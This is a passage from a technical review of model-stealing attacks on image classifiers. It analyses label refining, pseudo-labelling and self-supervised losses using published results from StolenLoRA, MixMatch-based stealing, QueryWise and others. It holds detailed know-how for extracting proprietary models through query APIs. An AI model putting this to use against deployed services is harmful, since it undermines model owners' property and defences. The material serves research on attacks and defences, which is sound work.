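and dog wins only if $r < (1-\mu)\,d$, which is 0.05 in the example. If the substitute moves 2% of the way per epoch, label and prediction settle at 0.33 for cat and 0.58 for dog. If it moves 10% of the way, they settle at 0.60 and 0.35, and the label never changes class. So refining is a race against memorisation. What slows memorisation down is the rest of the transfer set: if most similar pictures have the label "dog", training on them keeps pulling the prediction back.

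The update also weakens the image's influence on training. The gradient depends on the difference $p - q$, and each update multiplies this difference by $\mu$ even if the substitute has learned nothing in between. After eleven updates with $\mu = 0.9$, a label that the substitute has not fit at all contributes less than a third of its original gradient.

### Self-adaptive training

The update rule comes from research on training with wrong labels. In *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random classes and trained a network in the ordinary way. By the end, the network reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Partway through, however, its predictions were more accurate than the labels it was training on: they matched the true class on 80% of the training images, although only 60% of the labels were untouched.

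A simpler way to use those predictions would be to train on a fixed mixture, with a weight of 0.9 on the given label and 0.1 on the current prediction. Huang and colleagues rejected this because it can never correct a wrong label. If a dog is labelled "cat", the target probability for dog stays at or below 0.1, even when the network is certain the image shows a dog. A running average can go above that limit because the original label's weight shrinks with every update.

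They kept the labels fixed for the first 60 of 200 epochs because early predictions are unreliable, then updated them once per epoch with a momentum of 0.9. They also weighted each image by the largest probability in its label, so an image counts for less while its label is split between classes. In the example above, the weight would fall from 1 to 0.48 as the label changes from cat to dog, then climb back towards 0.7.

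The table shows test accuracy with 40% and 80% of the training labels replaced at random.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 81.82% | 60.99% | 48.60% | 17.28% |
| Label smoothing | 71.59% | 28.19% | 53.84% | 9.74% |
| Self-adaptive training | 92.64% | 78.58% | 71.38% | 38.72% |
| Without the weighting | 92.49% | 78.10% | 69.52% | 36.78% |
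| Without the moving average | 72.00% | 28.17% | 50.93% | 11.57% |

The moving average accounts for nearly all of the improvement. When 40% of the labels were replaced with random ones, it repaired enough of them that the refined labels favoured the true class for 94.6% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 81.1% of the ImageNet ones. On ImageNet, the method raised accuracy from 69.5% to 71.5% with 40% random labels, and from 76.8% to 77.2% with the original labels. The smaller gain may also come from repairs, since ImageNet's original labels contain some errors.

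The method is insensitive to its settings, as Huang and colleagues say, but only within a range. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, a momentum of 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 gave between 91.9% and 92.6% accuracy, but 0.99 gave 84.4%. At that momentum, a wrong label still has a quarter of its original weight after all 140 updates, so the network has plenty of time to memorise it. Waiting 100 epochs before the first update gave 88.8%, probably for the same reason, and waiting only 20 gave 89.6%. Very small networks can do worse with the method than without it, because their predictions never become good enough to correct the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 15% random labels, this happened only with networks about a tenth of the usual size.

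Random labels are the easiest errors for this method to repair, as they are for self-distillation. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), an extended version of the work, also found consistent improvements with asymmetric noise, where errors favour particular classes. This is closer to the errors of a victim that tends to confuse cats with dogs. But the researchers still chose at random which images to mislabel, whereas a victim's mistakes are systematic, such as labelling every fox as a dog.

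### Repaired or overwritten

If the picture in the example shows a dog, the eleventh update corrects its label. If the picture shows a cat and "cat" was the victim's true answer, the same update replaces an answer that the attacker paid for with the substitute's mistake. The formula contains only the label and the prediction, so the update is the same in both cases.

Refining makes the favoured classes more accurate overall only if the predictions on the training images are right more often than the labels are. In the CIFAR-10 experiment they were, by 80% to 60%. A thief who has labels from a good victim usually faces the opposite situation. Suppose that the victim is right on 900 of 1,000 images and the substitute on 700:

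| | Victim right | Victim wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute right | 670 | 30 |
| Substitute wrong | 230 | 70 |

If every label moved all the way to the substitute's prediction, refining would repair 30 labels and ruin 230.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained 180 substitutes against each of three CIFAR-10 victims and found that substitutes copy a victim's correct answers much better than its mistakes. The victim's labels that differ from a substitute's predictions are therefore more likely than average to be wrong, which favours replacing them. If the two models in the table also give different classes on 40 of the 70 images that both get wrong, they disagree on 300 images, and the victim is wrong on 70 of those, or 23%, compared with 10% overall. That is still far too few to make replacing all these labels worthwhile. Replacement is even worse for an attacker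 who wants the substitute to agree with the victim, because the victim's answer is then correct by definition.

Refining a good label can still help if it stops early enough. After five updates, the label in the example is (0.672, 0.287, 0.041). Cat still has the highest probability, and dog is now well ahead of truck, a difference that a hard label leaves out. If the picture is a cat that looks somewhat like a dog, this is close to what the attacker hoped to recover from an API that returns only class names. After twenty updates, however, the label is wrong. The outcome depends on the momentum, the number of updates and how fast the substitute learns, and the attacker can't easily tell whether refinement has improved the label or made it wrong without trustworthy labels to check against.

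Pseudo-labels differ from the victim model's labels because the attacker hasn't paid for them and often has less reason to trust them. If an attacker prompts an image generator for a yellowthroat and it produces some other bird, the label "yellowthroat" is wrong, and a substitute already trained on many of the victim's labels may well predict a better one.

### From noisy labels to stolen models

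Yixu Wang and Xianming Lin published "Enhance Model Stealing Attack via Label Refining", a four-page conference paper, in 2022. The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues lists it as an attack on an API that returns only hard labels, by someone who has images of the same kind as the victim's training data but from a different source. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) groups it with attacks that select images from an existing pool. Wang and Lin's victims were ResNet-34 classifiers for CIFAR-10, SVHN, Caltech256 and CUBS200, the same architecture and tasks as in *Black-Box Dissector*, which has the same first author. But the attacker in *Black-Box Dissector* had only unrelated photographs, so comparing the two attacks' accuracies wouldn't show which treatment of the labels works better. The survey records the attacks' set-ups but not their results, so it doesn't show how much accuracy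 refining added.

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later attack, writes out the moving-average update and reports the attack's results with and without it. The paper doesn't cite self-adaptive training, but its discussion of the ablation calls the refining step "SAT" without explaining the abbreviation, so the step very likely comes from there.

The attack targets classifiers that developers have built with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A developer takes a large public model, called the backbone, freezes its weights, and trains a small correction to some of its layers. If $W$ is a frozen weight matrix, the adapted layer uses

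$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, $W$ has 589,824 weights. At rank 4, the setting in StolenLoRA, $B$ is 768 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 768, so the developer trains only 6,144 numbers, about 1% as many. Everything else in the layer is public.

In the same-backbone setting, the attacker starts from the victim's own backbone and has to learn only the correction. In the cross-backbone setting, the attacker doesn't know which public model the developer used and starts from another one. The victims in these experiments used a vision transformer, a type of image network, trained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled images. The cross-backbone attacker used a transformer of the same size trained as a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of photographs without seeing class names. This is a demanding version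 of the setting because the two backbones differ in both their data and their training method.

### How StolenLoRA labels its images

The attacker needs the names of the victim's classes. A language model, GPT-4o mini, turns each name into many image descriptions that specify a subject, background, angle or pose, lighting and style. An image generator, SDXL-Turbo, then draws one picture per description. Each picture's pseudo-label is the class named in its prompt.

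In the simple version of the attack, which Wang and colleagues call StolenLoRA-Rand, the attacker sends these pictures to the victim and trains on the answers. The full strategy tries to avoid paying for answers that the attacker can guess. It starts with ten pictures per class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species, and trains a first substitute on the prompt labels alone. Then it repeats the following steps until the budget runs out:

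1. Generate one and a half times as many new pictures as the round has queries.
2. Run the substitute on them. If it predicts the class in the prompt with a confidence of at least 0.95, keep the picture with that class as its label.
3. Put all the other pictures in an uncertain group and send the victim those on which the substitute is least confident.
4. Train the substitute on the kept pictures and the victim's answers together, refining all the labels as it trains.

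With 1,000 queries in a round, the attacker generates 1,500 pictures. If the substitute confidently predicts the prompted class for 400 of them, 1,100 are left, of which the attacker sends 1,000 to the victim and discards 100. The choice of which pictures to discard is odd. Suppose the prompt asked for a hummingbird and the substitute predicts a yellowthroat with 98% confidence. The picture belongs to the uncertain group because prompt and prediction disagree, but the high confidence gives it the lowest priority for a query. Either the prompt label or the prediction must be wrong, so the victim's answer would be quite informative.

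The labels that refining can change most are not the ones that the attacker got for free. A kept picture has a label of 1 for its class and a prediction of at least 0.95 for the same class, so averaging the two hardly moves the label as long as the substitute doesn't change its mind. The substitute is much less likely to agree with the labels of the first 2,000 pictures, which no one has checked, or with the victim's answers to the uncertain ones. Much of the refining therefore falls on answers from a victim that is 86% to 99% accurate on its own test images. (The victim's answers would be less trustworthy if the defender randomised them, as in a defence that Wang and colleagues also tested.)

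They don't give a value for the momentum or mention a warm-up period. Self-adaptive training waits 60 epochs before it updates any labels, but their substitutes trained for only 20, so the same wait would have ruled out any updates. With a momentum of 0.9 and one update per epoch from the start, the victim's answer would have 12% of the weight in the final label.

### Results with 10,000 queries

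The main experiments compared StolenLoRA with four earlier attacks at the same budget, on classifiers of birds (CUBS200), everyday objects (Caltech256), indoor scenes (Indoor67), dishes (Food101) and flowers (Flowers102). Three of the attacks, Knockoff Nets, ActiveThief and E³, chose their queries from three million captioned web photographs. The fourth, a generator-based attack by Truong and colleagues, needs millions of queries and stayed below 3% accuracy on every task. The table gives test accuracy when the victim returned soft labels.

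| Task | Victim | Best earlier attack | Random querying | Full strategy | Full minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same backbone* | | | | | |
| CUBS200 | 88.09% | 72.33% | 75.35% | 73.23% | −2.12 |
| Caltech256 | 94.47% | 86.92% | 87.62% | 89.30% | +1.68 |
| Indoor67 | 85.52% | 81.43% | 82.38% | 82.61% | +0.23 |
| Food101 | 91.07% | 82.53% | 79.00% | 80.57% | +1.57 |
| Flowers102 | 98.66% | 80.67% | 93.74% | 87.46% | −6.28 |
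| *Different backbone* | | | | | |
| CUBS200 | 88.09% | 17.55% | 45.70% | 50.14% | +4.44 |
| Caltech256 | 94.47% | 48.17% | 51.75% | 65.01% | +13.26 |
| Indoor67 | 85.52% | 55.85% | 59.18% | 65.07% | +5.89 |
| Food101 | 91.07% | 40.58% | 43.16% | 44.53% | +1.37 |
| Flowers102 | 98.66% | 48.28% | 59.29% | 61.16% | +1.87 |

When the substitute and victim had different backbones, the full strategy did best on all five tasks. With the same backbone, it did a little worse than random querying on average, and plain Knockoff Nets beat both on Food101. The success rate, which is the substitute's accuracy divided by the victim's, reached 96.60% with the same backbone, on Indoor67, and at most 76.09% with different backbones. The abstract of *StolenLoRA* nevertheless gives a success rate of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios".

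The 6.28-point loss on Flowers102 is the clearest case against the full strategy. Both versions received 10,000 answers from the victim, about 98 per class, and the victim classified real flowers almost perfectly. Random querying used a representative sample of the synthetic pictures. The full strategy queried the pictures that confused the substitute, some of which may have been poor drawings, and used prompt labels for the easy ones. It then modified all the labels using the substitute's predictions. Any of these differences could have caused the loss, and Wang and colleagues didn't run the ablation on Flowers102, so we can't tell whether refining reduced the loss or added to it.

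### What refining added

The ablation covers CUBS200 and Indoor67. Setting its results beside those for random querying separates refining from the rest of the strategy.

| Task and setting | Random querying | Full strategy without refining | Full strategy | Gain from refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBS200, same backbone | 75.35% | 70.17% | 73.23% | 3.06 |
| Indoor67, same backbone | 82.38% | 80.97% | 82.61% | 1.64 |
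| CUBS200, different backbone | 45.70% | 48.21% | 50.14% | 1.93 |
| Indoor67, different backbone | 59.18% | 64.10% | 65.07% | 0.97 |

Refining raised accuracy in all four cases and needed no extra queries. But when the victim and substitute had the same backbone, it mostly recovered accuracy that the rest of the strategy had lost. On CUBS200, pseudo-labels and selective queries together lowered accuracy by 5.18 points, and refining recovered 3.06 of them. An attacker who knew the backbone would have done better on that dataset by sending random pictures and using none of the three methods. On Indoor67, refining turned a loss of 1.41 points into a gain of 0.23. When the backbones differed, the other components raised accuracy on their own, and refining added less.

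On both tasks, the gain from refining was larger when the substitute and victim had the same backbone. This doesn't fit the paper's explanation very well, since Wang and colleagues present refining as a way to bridge the gap between the two models, especially when their backbones differ, and to reduce the effect of differences between synthetic and real images. A simpler account is that refining works when the substitute's predictions are good enough to correct the labels. A same-backbone substitute with over 70% accuracy on birds can correct some of the prompt labels, while a cross-backbone substitute that is wrong half the time is less able to. This account fits the results, but it is a guess based on only two tasks.

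The gains are also no larger than the effect of small changes elsewhere in the attack. The paper reports results for different values of the confidence threshold:

| Task and setting | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBS200, same backbone | 70.68% | 74.04% | 73.23% | 73.31% |
| Indoor67, same backbone | 78.81% | 81.19% | 82.61% | 81.19% |
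| CUBS200, different backbone | 48.43% | 48.52% | 50.14% | 49.86% |
| Indoor67, different backbone | 60.90% | 63.06% | 65.07% | 61.72% |

On Indoor67 with a different backbone, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 lowered accuracy by 3.35 points, more than three times what refining added there. It is unclear why such a small change would have so large an effect, and part of the difference may be chance. The tables give one result per setting and don't show how much results vary between runs. If they vary by a point or two, the 3.06-point gain from refining on CUBS200 is probably real, but the 0.97-point gain on Indoor67 might not be.

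Better images mattered at least as much as better labels. With random querying across backbones, using the larger GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini to write the image descriptions raised accuracy by 3.49 points on CUBS200 and 4.40 on Indoor67. Removing the language model lowered accuracy by 6.50 and 12.09 points. With the same backbone, switching to GPT-4o added less than a point on either task, less than refining the labels did.

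### Hard labels that beat soft ones

Wang and colleagues also repeated the attack with a victim that returned only class names. With the same backbone and random querying, accuracy on CUBS200 fell from 75.35% to 67.00%. This raised the number of errors by a third, though they call the decrease minor. Other tasks showed a similar trend. Across backbones, some substitutes lost a little accuracy and others gained, including those for Caltech256 and Indoor67. On Caltech256, accuracy with random querying rose from 51.75% to 56.69%.

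A gain of nearly five points from receiving less information is unusual and needs an explanation. In their review of 44 attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues report that every paper that compared the two kinds of answer found probabilities better.

Wang and colleagues suggest that hard labels act as a regulariser, preventing the substitute from overfitting to synthetic images. There are reasons to doubt this. Hard labels normally increase overfitting, and *Black-Box Dissector*, by the same first author, attributes overfitting to them. The attacker also generates the images in the same way in both settings, so if hard labels generally prevented overfitting to synthetic images, they should have helped with the same backbone too, where they lowered accuracy on birds by 8.35 points. The explanation could still hold if a substitute with a different backbone overfits to synthetic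 images more easily. Comparing its accuracy on synthetic and real images under both kinds of label would test this, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Another possible explanation is that some of the information in the victim's probabilities is specific to its backbone. Models with different backbones can both label a picture a canoe but differ on whether a kayak or a bathtub is the next most likely answer. A substitute that can train only a small correction to a different backbone may then use much of its limited capacity to match the victim's probabilities for the losing classes, which a hard label doesn't require. One of the paper's other experiments offers some support. Wang and colleagues trained a cross-backbone substitute on the victim's own training images, to get as close to a perfect copy as they could. Its probabilities still differed from the victim's, and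 more so on unrelated web photographs than on the victim's test images, which the researchers attribute to the backbones. If this explanation is right, a larger correction should shrink the advantage of hard labels. The explanation still wouldn't account for why only some of the tasks benefited.

StolenLoRA's ablation reports the same full-strategy results as its main experiments, where the victim returned its full probabilities. The measured gains of 1 to 3 points from refining therefore come from a setting where the victim's answers already showed which classes came second, and averaging them with the substitute's predictions could only dilute that information. An ablation with hard labels would have been a more useful test of refining. When an API returns only a single class name, there is more information for refining to recover, but the substitute is also less accurate at the start.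 StolenLoRA's experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

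## Pseudo-labels for inputs that were never sent to the victim

An attacker who has 50,000 photographs but can make only 250 queries gets no label from the victim for 49,750 of them. In semi-supervised learning, the attacker trains the substitute on the images the victim labelled and on many more whose labels the substitute predicts.

*MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) is one such method, designed for developers who can't afford to label all their data. Jagielski and colleagues then used it to steal models, getting the few labels it needs from the victim.

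### How MixMatch guesses a label

Each training step takes a batch of labelled images and an equally large batch of unlabelled ones. MixMatch then does the following:

1. **Alter and predict.** It makes two copies of each unlabelled image with random flips and crops, and runs the substitute on both. Suppose the predictions for cat, dog and truck are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1).
2. **Average.** The mean is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). *Black-Box Dissector* stops here and uses the average as the label.
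3. **Sharpen.** It applies a temperature of 0.5, which means squaring each probability and dividing by the new total. The squares are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, and the guess becomes about (0.60, 0.38, 0.02).
4. **Mix.** It blends each image with another one from the two batches, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion. If a photograph that the victim called a cat makes up 75% of the blend and the image above 25%, the label is about (0.90, 0.09, 0.01).

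The substitute trains on the blended images with the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(x,y)\in X} H\big(y,\, g(x)\big) \;+\; \frac{w}{K|U|}\sum_{(u,q)\in U} \big\|q - g(u)\big\|^2$$

where $X$ holds the blends made mostly of labelled images, $U$ those made mostly of unlabelled ones, and $K$ is the number of classes. The guesses get a squared error instead of cross-entropy because it is less sensitive to wrong guesses. If the guess is a certain "cat" and the substitute gives cat a probability of 0.001, the cross-entropy is 6.9, and it grows without limit as that probability falls. The squared distance between two probability vectors is never more than 2. Berthelot and colleagues also raised the weight $w$ gradually over the first 16,000 steps, so the earliest and worst guesses count for little.

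### Why sharpen a guess

Attackers often soften the victim's probabilities with a temperature above 1, because the smaller probabilities reflect resemblances between classes. MixMatch instead sharpens the substitute's probabilities, since a half-trained substitute that gives a cat picture 0.4 for dog may not have learned the difference yet.

Without sharpening, training on the guess would also change the substitute very little. If the substitute predicted (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for both copies, the average would equal each prediction, and the gradient would be zero. Sharpening makes the target slightly more confident than the prediction. If the substitute matched each new target exactly, its probability for cat would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.71, 0.86 and 0.97 over four rounds.

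This pushes the decision boundary away from the unlabelled images, which helps if the boundary belongs in the gaps between groups of similar images. Berthelot and colleagues describe this as a common assumption in semi-supervised learning, and it is reasonable when every image belongs to one of the classes. But sharpening amplifies any small lead, even when the leading class is wrong. In the example, the prediction for one of the two copies favoured "dog", and with a slightly different crop, sharpening could have raised the probability of "dog" instead.

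### Results with 250 to 4,000 queries

Jagielski and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 victim that was 95.75% accurate and an SVHN victim that was 97.36% accurate. They compared MixMatch with ordinary training on the queried images alone, running each five times.

| Task | Queries | Queried images only | MixMatch | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% | 34.63 | 74% |
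| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% | 17.16 | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% | 6.78 | 50% |
| SVHN | 250 | 79.25% | 95.82% | 16.57 | 80% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 89.47% | 96.87% | 7.40 | 70% |
| SVHN | 4,000 | 94.25% | 97.07% | 2.82 | 49% |

On both tasks, MixMatch with 250 queries produced a more accurate stolen model than ordinary training with 4,000. Agreement with the victim rose by similar amounts, reaching 88.79% on CIFAR-10 with 250 queries. These gains are far larger than any from refining the victim's own labels.

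MixMatch's gain in percentage points shrinks to about a fifth of its size as the budget grows from 250 to 4,000 queries, partly because the ordinary substitute makes fewer errors that could be removed. The share of those errors that MixMatch removes falls more slowly, and is still about half at 4,000 queries.

### The victim's own training images

The attacker in these experiments held the victim's entire training set, with the labels removed. Jagielski and colleagues state this assumption, which they made to test whether semi-supervised learning could work at all. *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023), a later paper on protecting deployed models, describes the attack with the same assumption. Real attackers rarely have this advantage. Every image in the set belongs to one of the victim's ten classes and resembles the test images, and the victim almost certainly labels nearly all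 of them correctly because it was trained on them.

The attacker may also have gained little from the victim that they couldn't have bought elsewhere. Berthelot and colleagues ran MixMatch on CIFAR-10 with true labels and got 88.92% accuracy with 250 labels and 93.76% with 4,000. The stolen labels gave 87.98% and 93.29%. An attacker who labelled 250 pictures by hand would therefore have done about as well. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, quote a price of $0.04 per label from an Amazon labelling service, so 250 labels would cost $10.

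Shafran and colleagues make this objection about model stealing in general. They found that access to images from the victim's data distribution mattered more than how the attacker chose queries. An attacker with such images did nearly as well with true labels as with the victim's class names or full probabilities. They mention medical images as an exception, because expert labels are expensive.

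Guessed labels are harder to justify for images unrelated to the victim's training data. Training a victim to tell cats from dogs tends to keep its decision boundary away from dense groups of cat or dog images, but nothing keeps the boundary from running through a dense group of teapot images.

### How a wrong guess spreads

A substitute that trains on its own mistakes becomes more confident in them, which researchers call confirmation bias. One mistake can also cause others. Suppose a single number describes each picture, and the victim labels pictures below 50 "cat" and those above 50 "dog". The attacker has queried two pictures, a cat at 10 and a dog at 60, and also has unlabelled pictures at 40, 30 and 22, all of which the victim would label "cat". The substitute gives each picture the class of the nearest labelled one, counting earlier guesses as labels.

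| Picture | Nearest labelled picture | Guess | Guess from the victim's two labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | dog at 60 | dog (wrong) | dog (wrong) |
| 30 | "dog" at 40 | dog (wrong) | cat |
| 22 | "dog" at 30 | dog (wrong) | cat |

The first wrong guess caused errors in two other guesses that would otherwise have been correct. A confidence threshold can prevent this by accepting only the most confident guesses in each round. If the substitute accepts a guess only when the nearest labelled picture is within 15, it first labels the picture at 22 as a cat, because the cat at 10 is 12 away. It can then label the picture at 30 from the one at 22, and the picture at 40 from the one at 30. All three guesses are correct.

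A threshold fails when the substitute is confident in a wrong label. Suppose we add a picture at 48, which the victim would label a cat. It is 12 away from the dog at 60, so the substitute accepts it as a dog and then labels the picture at 40 a dog too. A stricter threshold would reject more of these wrong labels, but the images that pass would be the ones the substitute already classifies well, as with the 0.95 threshold in StolenLoRA.

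Someone who can add images to the pool can cause such errors on purpose. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack that needs to control 0.1% of the unlabelled images, whereas comparable attacks on ordinary training had to control 1% of the labelled images. In principle, a thief who collects unlabelled images from the web faces the same risk.

### Tests with other images

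In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) tested guessed labels in a more realistic setting. The attacker could send 5,000 queries, received only class names, and had images from a different source than the victim's training data. One victim was a model for detecting gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images, and the attacker's pool was 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos. A second victim was for diagnosing COVID-19 from lung ultrasound.

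The QueryWise attack first trains an anchor model on the queried images alone, then trains the final substitute on all the images. The pseudo-labels for unqueried images come from the anchor and from a slowly changing average of the final substitute's weights. The average makes the pseudo-labels steadier, and the anchor limits how far they can drift from the victim's answers. The attack uses an unqueried image only if the anchor's confidence is above 0.95.

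QueryWise then softens the guesses with a temperature of 1.5, whereas MixMatch would sharpen them. Sharpening is unnecessary because guesses that pass the threshold are already confident enough. Softening turns (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) into about (0.87, 0.09, 0.04). Training applies the same temperature to the substitute's predictions, as in ordinary distillation.

The table gives accuracy with 5,000 queries, for random images and for images chosen by ActiveThief's k-Center rule.

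| Task | Random | Random, QueryWise | k-Center | k-Center, QueryWise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder cancer | 66.39% | 71.31% | 71.31% | 72.95% |
| COVID-19 | 65.97% | 63.87% | 65.55% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.89% | 73.07% | 68.02% | 74.85% |
| SVHN | 67.54% | 70.83% | 72.78% | 76.58% |
| MNIST | 80.55% | 80.00% | 71.92% | 85.08% |
| Caltech256 | 39.77% | 45.19% | 44.66% | 50.48% |
| Indoor67 | 33.36% | 36.12% | 40.37% | 42.24% |
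| CUBS200 | 14.74% | 14.67% | 18.57% | 20.21% |

QueryWise improved accuracy in most cases, so pseudo-labels can help even without the victim's own training images. With random queries on CIFAR-10, it added 7.18 points, close to the 6.78 that MixMatch added with 4,000 queries. But the QueryWise substitute started from a much lower accuracy, so its gain removed 21% of its errors, compared with half for MixMatch.

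The medical results are uncertain. All the gallbladder accuracies are multiples of 1/122, which suggests a test set of 122 images. The gain from 66.39% to 71.31% would then be six more images classified correctly. FixMatch, a popular semi-supervised method that trains on confident pseudo-labels, reached 65.57%, which would be one fewer correct image than training without pseudo-labels. On COVID-19, QueryWise lowered accuracy by 2.10 points, and accuracy on actual COVID-19 cases fell from 40.13% to 33.12%, though agreement with the victim rose slightly.

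QueryWise also trains on the anchor's predictions for queried images and corrects for classes that are rare among the victim's answers, so the gains can't all come from guessing labels for unqueried images.

Raj and colleagues also ran *Black-Box Dissector*, which averages the substitute's predictions but has no confidence threshold. With 5,000 random queries, it reached 47.04% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.89% from using the queried images alone. It also did worse on SVHN and MNIST, but slightly better on the other three natural-image tasks. Dissector's original experiments had shown a gain on CIFAR-10 at 30,000 queries. Poor predictions from a weak early substitute could explain the difference, though Raj and colleagues may also have tuned the attack less carefully than its designers did.

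*Army of Thieves* gives a cleaner test, because Jindal and colleagues measured accuracy before and after adding the pseudo-labels. They used 30,000 hard-label queries and a pool of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The substitute was an ensemble of five networks that decided by majority vote. The attacker queried either the images where the networks' average prediction was most uncertain (consensus) or those where the networks disagreed most about the class (voting).

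Once the query budget ran out, the ensemble labelled the remaining images. It kept an image only if all five networks predicted the same class with a confidence of at least 0.9 and flipping the image hardly changed their predictions. The networks then trained on strongly altered versions of these images, alongside the images the victim had labelled.

| Queries chosen by | Guessed labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUBS200 |
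|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | no | 81.90% | 48.62% | 62.76% | 38.83% |
| Consensus | yes | 82.50% | 50.09% | 60.81% | 39.29% |
| Voting | no | 82.93% | 47.86% | 64.75% | 33.32% |
| Voting | yes | 83.06% | 49.90% | 62.57% | 30.79% |

Over the eight comparisons, the guesses lowered accuracy by a quarter of a point on average. They raised it on both CIFAR tasks and lowered it on Caltech256 under either selection rule. Jindal and colleagues attribute the losses to class imbalance. On CUBS200, the ensemble made many confident guesses for the same classes that were common among the victim's answers. Training on these guesses reinforced what the networks had already learned, to the detriment of the rarer classes. A limit of 100 guessed images per class didn't solve the problem, since it can't supply images for classes where the ensemble is never confident.

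The set-up also left little room for pseudo-labels to help. On CIFAR-10, the limit allowed at most 1,000 pseudo-labelled images alongside 27,000 that the victim had labelled. All five networks had also already trained on ImageNet with its original labels, so the unqueried photographs were not new to them. The choice of network mattered more than the pseudo-labels. EfficientNet alone reached 87.61% on CIFAR-10, while the ensemble that included it reached 83.06%.

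### Very small budgets

Pseudo-labels should matter most when the attacker has very few labels from the victim. *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation* (Hondru and Ionescu, 2023) tested this with as few as ten queries in total. A generator produced the pool of images from the CIFAR-10 class names.

To label an unqueried image, the attack uses the substitute's internal features to find the five most similar queried images, then averages the victim's labels for them, giving closer images more weight. The pseudo-label therefore comes from the victim's answers, and the substitute is used only to measure similarity. The attack discards a pseudo-label that contradicts the class in the image's prompt, which happens for about 2% of images. It also favours typical images of each class when choosing queries.

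The table gives agreement with a victim that returned soft labels, averaged over five runs.

| Queries | Queried images only | Chosen queries | Guessed labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 20.7% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 25.9% | 26.5% | 25.6% | 36.1% |
| 40 | 27.7% | 29.9% | 28.5% | 40.9% |
| 320 | 39.2% | 43.9% | 46.4% | 47.2% |
| 1,280 | 46.6% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| 5,120 | 52.5% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 53.5% |
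| 40,960 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |

At 20 and 40 queries, neither component did much alone, but together they added 10 and 13 points. This is probably because, with so few queries, each of the victim's answers spreads to many neighbours, so it matters a lot whether the queried image is typical of its class. By 5,120 queries, the gain was about one point, less than the variation between runs. At 40,960 queries, the gain could hardly come from guessed labels, because few of the roughly 42,500 images in the training pool were left to guess.

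Hondru and Ionescu also compared the pseudo-labels with the labels the victim would have given, and found them accurate at every budget. Yet the substitute agreed with the victim on only 26% to 68% of real test images. The low agreement probably came less from wrong pseudo-labels than from generated images that didn't prepare the substitute well enough for real ones, a problem that better labels can't fix.

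### Learning from unlabelled images without guessing

An attacker can avoid confirmation bias by giving the substitute a task whose answers are known for every image. Jagielski and colleagues did this with a rotation loss. They turned each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a second output of the substitute to tell which rotation they had applied:

$$L_R = \frac{1}{4|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\sum_{j=0}^{3} H\big(e_j,\, r_\theta(R_j u)\big)$$

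Here $R_j$ turns the image by $j$ quarter turns, $e_j$ is the hard label for that rotation, and $r_\theta$ is the second output. To detect that a dog is upside down, the network has to recognise legs, heads and ground, and these features also help it classify dogs. The two outputs share all layers but the last, so the classifier benefits from the features learned on the rotation task.

They tested the rotation loss in the attack on the ImageNet classifier described earlier, with a tenth of the ImageNet training images as queries and the rest as unlabelled data. The table shows the change in top-5 accuracy and top-5 agreement, in points, from adding the loss.

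| Labels for the queried images | ResNet, 50 layers | ResNet, 200 layers |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own | +0.41 / +1.19 | +1.60 / +1.33 |
| All 1,000 probabilities | +0.05 / +0.55 | +1.36 / +1.80 |
| Top 5 probabilities | −0.13 / +0.07 | +1.11 / +0.87 |

Adding the rotation loss to training on the victim's labels gave the smaller network almost no gain in accuracy but raised the larger one's by more than a percentage point. The larger network improved by about the same amount when the loss was added to training on ImageNet's labels, so most of the gain was in addition to the benefit of the stolen labels. The best stolen model's top prediction was correct for 64.5% of images, compared with 62.5% for training on ImageNet's labels with the rotation loss and 61.2% without it.

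These gains are much smaller than MixMatch's, but the tasks and query budgets differ. A tenth of ImageNet is about 130,000 queries, and semi-supervised methods help least when labels are plentiful.

*SwiftThief* (Lee, Han and Lee) uses contrastive learning on both queried and unqueried images for a similar purpose. Contrastive learning usually trains a network to produce similar internal features for two altered copies of one image and different features for different images. Like the rotation loss, it assigns no class to unqueried images, so it can't mislabel them. The substitute still has to learn from the victim's answers which group of similar images is called "cat".

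## How to tell whether better labels caused the gain

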